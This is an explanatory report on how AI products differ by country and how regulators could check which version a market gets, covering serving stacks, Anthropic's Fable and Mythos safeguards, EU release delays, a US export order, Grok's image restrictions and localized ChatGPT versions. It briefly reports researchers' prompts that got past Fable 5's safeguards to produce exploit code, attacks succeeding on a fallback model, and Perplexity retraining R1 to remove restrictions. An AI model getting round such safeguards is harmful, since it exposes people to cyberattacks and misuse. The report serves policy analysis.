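# Regional versions of AI models: how they differ in safety and how regulators could check which version each market receives

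## How one AI model becomes different products in different countries

A regional version of an AI model is a form of an AI product whose weights, instructions, filters or functions differ by country. Companies make regional versions because a law forbids some kinds of content, a government restricts exports, they want to delay answering a regulator's questions, or a model handles the local language badly. Many of the differences are harmless, but some affect safety behaviour, meaning what a model does with dangerous, illegal or sensitive requests and how reliably its safeguards work. A test of that behaviour covers only the version tested. If people in another country use a different version, the results may not apply to it, and the authorities there have few ways of finding out which version they got.

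A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights, so changing the weights changes the model itself. Companies mostly do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For instance, training a model on several thousand legal questions, each with the answer a Brazilian lawyer would give, will shift its answers toward Brazilian law. The serving stack is everything between the user and the weights: routing, hidden instructions, filters, tools and numerical settings.

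Anyone who holds a model's weight file can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and two parties who get the same 64 can be practically certain that they hold the same file. An inspector could use a hash to check whether the model in Jakarta is the one that passed its tests in London. However, the comparison shows only whether the files are identical, so a model whose weights the company merely rounded to save memory fails in the same way as a model that has lost its safety training. A hash also can't show which file produced the reply on a user's screen. That requires attestation, a hardware-signed statement about which code and data a machine has loaded.

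### From the phone to the answer

Suppose someone in Nairobi uses a phone to ask a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The request passes through seven steps, roughly in the order below, though some providers merge or swap a few. The provider can vary each step by country.

| Step | What a provider can vary by country | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and location check | Who gets in, and with which functions | No |
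| Routing | Which model answers, and in which data centre | Only if the hash comes from the machine that answered |
| Hidden instructions | Tone, topics to avoid, references to local law | No |
| Input filter | Which requests never reach the main model | No |
| Weights and numerical settings | A retuned or rounded model; the amount of randomness | Yes for the model file, no for settings and add-ons |
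| Tools | Search results, code execution, missing functions | No |
| Output filter | Which answers the user never sees | No |

The provider's servers first determine whether to serve the request. They check the phone's internet address, which usually indicates a country, and account details such as a billing address or phone number. The provider can use this information to refuse the whole service or a single function, such as image generation. Refusing service based on a user's apparent location is called geoblocking. Users get around it with a virtual private network, which relays their traffic through a computer abroad. Testers similarly rent a connection, called a vantage point, in the country they want to examine and query the service from there.

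Routing software then picks a data centre and a model. A large provider runs many models at once, and the name shown on screen does not determine which one replies. If a provider sent Kenyan traffic to a smaller and cheaper model, the flagship's file would not change, so its hash would still match.

Before a user's question reaches the model, the software puts a text called the system prompt, which the user does not see, in front of it. The system prompt can be a few lines or many pages long, and it affects how safely the model responds. The American AI company Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a report on pre-release tests, that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's own chat service, largely dealt with the problem. Three months later, the *System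 Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did when tested without the claude.ai safety instructions, and that adding them improved the results. Other companies build apps on the same weights through the API, the interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Those apps have no such instructions unless their developers write them.

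The input filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that reads the request and decides whether the main model may answer it. It can block the request or send it to another model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The company linked distillation to large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries. A distillation filter can affect users in some countries more than others, even if it contains no country names.

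To generate an answer, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Numerical settings control how random the pick is and how finely the machine rounds its arithmetic. Adapters and steering vectors can also change the model's behaviour at this step without changing its main file, so a hash of that file would not detect them. An adapter is a small extra set of trained numbers that runs alongside the original weights. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push it toward or away from some behaviour.

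Fable 5 apparently launched with a safeguard of this type. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the first version of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic limited the model's help with building advanced language models through altered prompts, steering vectors or small add-on training, without notifying the user. The wiki puts the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%. A wiki summary is weak evidence for the mechanism, but the system card's changelog confirms that the safeguard was replaced within two days of launch by one that passes the request to an older model. A product's behaviour can therefore change within days while its name stays the same, and a launch-day test would have been out of date on this point.

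The model may use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Two copies of the same weights will answer differently if one searches an index from which the provider has removed certain news sites. Finally, an output filter checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut off or replace what the user sees.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two products

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, identifies the safeguards as the only difference. Anthropic's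 system card for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes "identical model weights". An inspector who compared hashes of the weights would find a perfect match between two products with different safeguards and different access rules.

The difference comes mostly from the input filter and routing. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers who use the API have to set up their own fallback. Two apps in the same city that both advertise Fable 5.2 can therefore treat the same flagged question differently.

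How much the two products differ depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a wider gap of 5.1 points for the 5.1 pair on the related Terminal-Bench, and attributes it to cybersecurity filters that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's early data for Fable 5 showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. But in tests of offensive hacking, with the filters set to block requests rather than divert them, Fable 5 made no progress, while Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A tester who compared the two on everyday questions would probably conclude that they were the same product and miss how they differ on the requests that matter most for safety.

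The fallback model needs testing too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release ran on the fallback model, after the safeguards had passed the request to it. Someone who studied only Fable's weights would have missed these attacks.

Benchmark scores need careful labels for the same reason. The product page's benchmark table has a column for Fable 5.2, but its entries for two cybersecurity tests and one protein-design test are Mythos 5.2 scores. Anthropic marks these entries and specifies in its system cards which configuration each section covers. Anyone who copied the column without the marks would credit Fable with abilities that its filters block. Many users made the opposite mistake when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, insisting that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took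 a day to show that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

One model can also have more than two configurations. At the June launch, Anthropic planned a third for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. Anthropic vets customers to decide who gets each configuration, and this case is not evidence that it filters by country. But it does show that Anthropic can vary safeguards by customer, and the same method could apply to every account in a country such as France.

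### Three meanings of "where"

"The version in France" can mean the version for users who are in France, for accounts registered there, or for answers computed in a data centre there. A French employee of a Canadian bank, on a business trip to Singapore, may get an answer computed in Virginia. Which country's version the employee gets depends on which fact the provider's software checks, and it may check different facts at different steps. For example, it may use the internet address for geoblocking, the account to decide which features to offer, and the data centre's location for privacy law.

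Businesses already pay to control where a model runs. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page for developers, describes a setting for the location of inference, the computation that turns a request into an answer. The default, "global", lets the company use any available site. The alternative, "us", costs 1.1 times the normal price for Fable 5.2. A separate setting governs where the company stores data and runs code. Neither setting covers connected services such as Slack, which process data on their own machines. Anthropic warns customers of its US-only option that those machines may be outside the US. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also treats where it stores a customer's content and where the model runs as separate choices.

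Where a model processes requests can be a hard requirement. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a global organization headquartered in the US whose compliance team insisted that Amazon's cloud process every request in London, not merely receive it from there. The newest interface to the model could not do this when the engineers first tried it, so they went back to an older one.

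None of the three meanings covers nationality, which a government may care about more. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the US and those on the company's staff. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models.

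Testing from Nairobi fixes only the user's apparent location. If the tester's account is German, the result applies to that combination of location and account, and to whichever data centre handled the request. A second tester in Nairobi with a Kenyan account may see something different, even if neither tester has made an error.

### Withheld, filtered, retuned

A company can vary its AI product between countries in three ways. It can withhold a model from a country or release it there late, so that people use an older model or a competitor's. It can keep the same weights but change the system around them, for example by using different instructions, stricter classifiers or fewer tools. It can also fine-tune the model for a country, which changes the weights.

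Whether existing test results apply to a country's version depends on how that version differs. If a company withholds a new model from a country, tests of that model don't apply to what people there are using, but tests of the older model still do. If the company adds filters, tests of the weights alone still show what the model can do, but someone has to test the whole product again. If the company retunes the model, both sets of results may no longer hold, because fine-tuning for one purpose can change unrelated behaviour.

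Outsiders often find it hard to tell filtering from retuning. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) announced a pilot of a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around local curricula. The company promised that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. It also promised that ChatGPT will mark each omission required by law and state what type of information was removed and why. Users could check some of these promises about behaviour. However, OpenAI did not specify in the statement whether it adapts the model's weights or only its instructions, which determines how much of the original safety testing still applies.

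A regulator needs to check separately whether a version is safe and whether it is the version that was tested. A product can match the tested version and still be dangerous if the testers examined it badly or did not test it in the local language. It can also differ from the tested version and be safer, for example when a country requires a stricter filter. Checking safety requires new tests on the product as people in that country receive it, while checking identity requires comparing the product with a reference model, which is either a trusted copy of the tested model or a record of its answers.

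Different answers in two countries are not enough to prove that the versions differ. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in two ways, and Anthropic's system cards note that output quality varies by language. If a tester asks about cleaning products in Swahili from Nairobi and in English from London, any difference in the answers may come from the language rather than the version. Asking the question in Swahili many times from both cities would remove most of that doubt.

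## Models that arrive late or not at all

Companies can treat countries differently by releasing a model late in some of them or not at all. Outsiders can notice this more easily than a changed filter, because companies announce their launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, uses this kind of public information to compare access in the EU and the UK with access in the US. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

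In a study of 375 model releases, 11% (about 41) reached the EU late or never, against 7% (about 26) for the UK. The study lists 68 cases of delay or non-release, which is close to the sum of the two counts, so a model that was late in both markets probably counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

"Late" here means later than in the US. GovAI's summary gives no minimum delay and counts late releases together with models that never arrived. A minor model that arrived a week late may therefore count as much as a flagship model that never reached Europe.

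The researchers also found that the UK never had to wait for the best model available, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The EU had to wait once, in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked first and its web app arrived 71 days late. The API opened in the EU on the same day as in the US, so during those ten weeks someone in Paris could use the model in an app that another company had built on the API, but not on Anthropic's own site.

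A single release date hides such differences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), proposes recording four dates for each model: when the company announces it, when people can use it on the company's servers, when the company publishes the weights, and when a particular kind of user can actually run it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, opened its Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. To track regional gaps, a regulator would need these dates for each country.

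Delays became rarer over the eight years. GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 came late to the EU or the UK. It suggests that the companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, or that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. But this finding excludes Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, which were among the strongest models of those months and went only to selected organizations.

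### Who or what caused the delay

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three cases fall in neither group. Data protection law was the most common regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text models.

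The EU had more delays than the UK even though their data protection laws are broadly similar, so the wording of the law alone is unlikely to explain the difference. GovAI thinks the EU had more because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. That is plausible, but language support may also have played a part, since the EU has 24 official languages and a company that lacks support for some of them has more work to do there than in Britain.

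The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model's release. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) presented this as the main news. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) The finding holds for the period studied, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied during only ten of those 96 months, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

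Public sources may not give the real reason a model arrives late or not at all. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and notes that regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. A company that has both an unfinished product and an unanswered letter from a regulator can choose which to mention. Blaming the regulator shifts responsibility for the delay and puts pressure on lawmakers. A company in serious legal trouble might prefer to talk about product quality. Internal launch plans would settle the matter, but outside researchers rarely see them.

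*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) opens by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules, although GovAI attributes some of the cases to other causes. GovAI's study covers only four American companies and two markets besides the US, so it can't show how long people in Kenya or Brazil waited.

### Siri AI

Apple was not among the four companies, and its best-known delay came just after the study period ended. On June 8, 2026, it introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms.

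Apple says EU regulators interpret the DMA to mean that once Siri AI launches on iPhones in the EU, any rival assistant must get direct access to users' private data and the ability to control other apps. Apple argues that a rival could then read messages or make purchases, and that attackers who hijacked it could do the same. To reduce this risk, Apple proposed that rivals reach the same functions through an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal, and Apple has set no date for an EU launch.

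This is Apple's account, and Apple has a commercial interest in the dispute because it would rather not open the iPhone to competing assistants on the Commission's terms. Apple attributes the danger to the other assistants it would have to let in, and does not claim that Siri AI itself is unsafe for Europeans.

Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU do get Siri AI. The DMA's duties apply only to platforms the Commission has designated. It designated the iPhone's operating system in 2023 and the iPad's in 2024, but it has not designated the Mac's. Apple Watches don't get Siri AI because they need a paired iPhone that has it. The version of Siri therefore depends on the device as well as the country. Someone in France can have the new assistant on a laptop and the old one on a phone.

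### The order of June 12

Four days after Apple's announcement, American rather than European law forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

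The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and did not justify recalling the model, but it complied.

The press reported that Anthropic shut off Americans too because it could not check nationality. In its first announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), posted on the day of the order, Anthropic gave only the need "to ensure compliance" as its reason. It confirmed the press explanation on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

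The order restricted access by nationality, so blocking every country except the US would not have been enough. A French engineer in Boston would have kept access in breach of the order, and an American in Berlin, whom the order did not cover, would have lost it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls on users' nationality.

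The order was aimed at foreigners, but at first it produced no difference between countries because nobody had access to either model. A difference appeared on June 26, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including those abroad.

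### GPT-5.6: access by invitation

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and, citing a memo by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

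OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and objected to making this kind of process the default. The post does not mention a US-only limit, which was reported in an AFP story in Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the 20 approved partners may all have been American, but the post confirms only the limit to chosen customers.

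OpenAI knew each of its preview partners by name and could check them one at a time, while Anthropic's model was on general sale and the company had a few hours on a Friday evening to respond.

### How a geoblock finds out where someone is

A service open to the public has to use internet addresses and account details to guess where its users are. An internet address points to a country because regional registries assign blocks of addresses to network operators, and commercial databases list a country for each block. The account details can include the payment card's country of issue and the app-store account's region. Some geoblocks cover only one function, as when xAI blocked part of its Grok chatbot's image generation.

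Each clue is only indirect evidence of the user's location, and each can be wrong. An internet address shows where a connection enters the public internet, which can be the home country for a phone used abroad or the head office for an employee of a multinational. Blocks of addresses also change hands, and the databases that map them to places take time to update. Users can deliberately change their apparent location with a virtual private network. A payment card or phone number shows where someone opened the account, perhaps years ago.

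The clues can also conflict. A Nigerian student in Toronto who pays with a card from a Lagos bank has a Canadian internet connection and a Nigerian card. A provider that requires all the clues to agree locks out many travellers and migrants, while one that accepts any single clue lets in people who have just one foreign card or connection. To establish nationality, a provider would need to see identity documents, and checking those for millions of users would take a long time.

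Apps built on the API can also give people in blocked regions access to a model. The model's provider sees a request from the app developer's server, say in Texas, and may not know that the person typing is in Milan, so it has to rely on its contract with the developer. Once a company has published a model's weights, people can run the model without using the company's servers, so the company can't block them by location.

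Most users who see a notice that a service isn't available in their country will use something else. People with a strong reason to want the model, including security researchers and criminals, will try harder to get it. A geoblock can therefore reduce how widely people use a model in a country, but it is weak protection against a few determined users, who are the main worry with dangerous capabilities.

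### Since the EU gained enforcement powers

GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. If the Act makes companies hold models back, the effect should show from August 2 onward.

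There is little evidence so far. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported a case of late access on September 10. But the Mythos 5 launch and the American order came in the same week three months earlier, well before the EU gained its new powers. Mythos is also not on general sale, and Euronews filed the story under ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the access probably went to institutions rather than the public. The case fits GovAI's suggestion that US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

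Meta's next release may be a better test, given the company's record. In *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, and that this choice determines how the company has to file in Europe. The Act could therefore influence how a model is released as well as when.

### Is a late market safer?

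Many faults are found in the first days after a launch, so a country that gets the model later may avoid them. Anthropic replaced one hidden safeguard in Fable 5 within two days of the June launch, so a market that opened a week later would never have had the original.

The June shutdown led to the clearest correction. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. A pause can therefore improve a product, but in this case every country lost the faulty version and got the corrected one, so no region gained an advantage over another by waiting.

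GPT-5.6 comes closer to a regional case. OpenAI planned to use the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without interfering with normal work, and to adjust them before the wider release. Under that plan, anyone outside the preview would have received a more thoroughly tested product than the partners did. The announcement was made at launch, so it contains no results from the preview.

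Delays can also leave people using a less safe model while they wait. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company had said that Fable's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model", so by its own account customers went back to models with weaker protection. However, older models can usually do less harm, so weaker safeguards matter less. Newer models can also be less safe in some respects. Fable 5 at first handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. The older model may therefore have been better for a lonely teenager, while the newer one could be better for a company worried about attackers misusing AI.

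Users can also switch to another company's model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that holding a model back only delays people who can't get an adequate substitute. Substitutes became easier to find in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that anyone could download. People who run such a model on their own computers avoid the filters that a provider applies on its servers. In the June case, Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, which concerns one report and not everything that Mythos can do. If the finding is right, though, people could still get that particular ability elsewhere after Fable 5 was taken away.

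Delays in access to cybersecurity models could hurt defenders most. The University of Surrey white paper *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that network attackers and defenders both increasingly depend on frontier AI, and that the US has shown it can withdraw its models by decree. It describes this as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure. The staggered return of Mythos 5 lends some support to this argument. Selected American organizations regained access in two weeks, while attackers elsewhere were free to use whatever they could get.

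None of these cases shows one country receiving a corrected product while others kept the faulty one, or an injury or attack that happened because people were stuck with an older model. GovAI's summary gives the dates and causes of the delays, but not what Europeans used while they waited. To find out whether the EU was safer during its 71 days without the Claude 3 Opus app, someone would have had to record which chatbots people used instead, then test those chatbots and Claude 3 Opus with the same dangerous requests.

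## Models altered for a country

A company that launches in a country on time may still have to change its product there to comply with local law or meet a government customer's requests. It can do this by filtering or retuning. One well-documented case of filtering involves the chatbot Grok. The best-known case of retuning is a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but much less is publicly known about it.

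### Grok in January 2026

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to edit photos of real people, including children, to show them in underwear or naked. An outside researcher counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour during one day. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

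X announced its response on January 14, and *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the wording. X said it had stopped the Grok account, which users call on by mentioning it in a post, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it set no geographic limit on this rule. It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", but only where such images are illegal. X also limited image creation and editing through the account to paying subscribers.

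The two rules were easy to confuse. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens as if the editing ban applied only in some countries.

The announcement also did not mention the standalone Grok site, as Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times. The geoblock covered the Grok account and "Grok in X", the chatbot built into the social network. Under the announced rules, someone in London who was refused an image on X could therefore still get it from the same company on the standalone site.

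Reporters tested the restrictions the next day. The Associated Press found that free users could still edit images on the standalone website and app, and with the "Edit image" button on X. The tool also produced pictures of people in bikinis for a free account based in California. The Washington Times got the same result with the button on X, and staff at The Verge could still "nudify" images. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics told Wired that Grok's own site could generate nudity in ways that Grok on X could not.

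These tests show that the restrictions had large gaps, but they reveal little about whether the geoblock worked. Several used a button or a site that the announcement had not clearly covered. None of the reported tests sent the same request from both a country where the images are illegal and one where they are legal. The tests also took place within a day of the announcement, when X may still have been introducing the changes. To check the geoblock, a regulator would need to know where X considers the images illegal, then send identical requests from inside and outside those places through every Grok product. The European Commission said it would assess the changes, and the British regulator Ofcom continued its investigation.

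### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (February 6, 2026) that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. G42 is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

OpenAI officials confirmed to the news site Semafor that the company was fine-tuning a model for the UAE's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One anonymous person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but OpenAI may not have agreed to this.

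Ordinary residents were to keep the global ChatGPT, but Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to adapt it to Emirati laws that prohibit some content, and to tell users when a restriction applied. The UAE could then have two regional versions, a retuned one for officials and a filtered one for everyone else.

OpenAI's method of retuning would affect how inspectors could later check the model. Albergotti writes that the company does not retrain its models for local markets but "adds new layers" to them after the main training. This could mean an adapter, which would leave the hash of the main weight file unchanged, or it could be a loose description of fine-tuning, which would change the hash. Either method could also accidentally weaken the model's safeguards.

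Nine months later, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi announced a large expansion of their work together, but did not announce this chatbot. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency report, describes four agreements signed around November 2. One covers a project that translates government regulations into a form AI systems can use to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot on food imports is already running. Each assessment can be traced to a rule, and officials make the final decision. Under another agreement, the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's GPT models. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools.

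The state news agency does not mention a retuned ChatGPT. Checking permits does not require one, because the software can give an ordinary model the relevant regulation as text. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership to early 2026. That matches the date of the Semafor report, but it does not show that the two projects are the same. The government chatbot may be in use, unfinished or abandoned.

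The November projects depend on a different kind of regional product. OpenAI now lets eligible organizations have their requests processed in the UAE, where they could previously only store data, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that GPT-5.2 was the only model available under this option when it opened. An Emirati hospital that had to keep its processing in the country would have been limited to that model, even if OpenAI sold newer ones elsewhere. A requirement to process data locally can therefore create a regional version even if nobody retunes or filters a model.

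### The Estonian student pilot

Estonia's version has a less contentious purpose. It is a localized pilot that covers curricula and teaching methods, and it is part of the schools' use of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for education systems. In *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers.

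Those figures include everyone on ChatGPT Edu, not just users of a localized version. In February OpenAI called the localized ChatGPT a pilot, and in May it still described localizing the tools as part of the next phase. Many of the 20,000 students may therefore have been using much the same product as students elsewhere.

OpenAI is studying the Estonian deployment with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. It describes the research as a study of how AI affects learning. Because the users are young, it would also be useful to compare the safety behaviour of the localized and standard versions. For example, researchers could check whether the localized version responds as well as the standard one to a message about self-harm written in Estonian.

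Other countries may get similar products. OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries in January. The first group included both Estonia and the UAE, along with Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Singapore joined in May.

### What OpenAI promises about local versions

OpenAI published its rules for localization on the day of the Semafor report. The rules allow it to adapt ChatGPT to local languages, accents, laws and cultural norms. OpenAI promises to leave the facts intact and to mark anything it omits for legal reasons and any information it adds.

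The rules draw on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Some of its commitments cover every use of the models, and others only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

| Promise | Where it applies | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, such as weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance | Everywhere | Partly: testers can send dangerous requests, but can't see what a customer does with the model |
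| No use for manipulation, targeted exclusion or eroding civic participation | Everywhere | Rarely: this depends on the customer's purpose |
| Protection of users' privacy | Everywhere | Not from the answers alone |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | OpenAI's consumer products | Yes, with a fixed list of emergency questions |
| Same substance and balance of facts | OpenAI's consumer products | Partly: testers can compare answers, but may disagree about balance |
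| A notice for each legal omission and each addition | OpenAI's consumer products | Partly: unmarked differences between countries would be a warning sign |
| No hidden instructions that deliberately compromise objectivity | OpenAI's consumer products | Not without seeing the instructions |

The promise in the last row comes from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Even a developer who builds an app on the API may not know that OpenAI has inserted such instructions, or what they contain.

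The promised notices work better with filters than with retuning. When a filter removes part of an answer, the software can record the removal and add a notice. A model retuned to avoid a subject may never mention it, so the software has no removal to report. OpenAI could train the model to add the notice itself, but that would work only if the model recognized what it had left out. If outsiders had access to both the local and global versions, a tester could look for unreported omissions by asking each the same questions many times.

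OpenAI stated in its February summary that localization will not override the binding rules. The October 2025 Model Spec contains the same commitment "except as it relates to legal compliance", an exception the summary leaves out. The exception is understandable, because a company can't promise to ignore the law in every country where it operates. But it matters most in countries where the law forbids criticism of the government, and the user's main protection there is the notice.

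The consumer promises probably don't cover a version made for a government. OpenAI encourages API developers and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, but does not require it. If the UAE government built its chatbot on the API or bought it as an organization, only OpenAI's usage policies and the promises that apply everywhere would bind it. Those promises rule out manipulation, but OpenAI would have to decide whether repeating the monarchy's line counts. The requirement to be objective would not settle the question, because objectivity is a default that OpenAI lets developers override with explicit instructions.

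Estonian students may be in a similar position, since they get ChatGPT Edu through an education system and not as consumers. But OpenAI used their pilot as its main example when it announced the localization rules, so it may intend to apply the stricter promises to them. It would help if the company stated this in its agreement with Estonia.

OpenAI says that people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This helps an Emirati who wants a second answer, as long as the consumer version remains available, but not someone whose application an official is checking with the government's version.

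OpenAI has published *Model Spec Evals*, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. An outside researcher with access could run it on both a local and a global version of a model. However, OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, so a good result would not rule out filters or other local changes around the model.

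### Products made for China

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so most products there come from Chinese companies. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must also file with the authorities.

DeepSeek used both filtering and training to make R1 meet such requirements. Users saw the DeepSeek app begin to answer politically sensitive questions before an output filter replaced the text with a refusal. The downloadable weights came without that filter, but the model still refused some questions or repeated the official position, as it had learned to do in training. The American company Perplexity then used further training to remove these political restrictions, and released the result as R1 1776.

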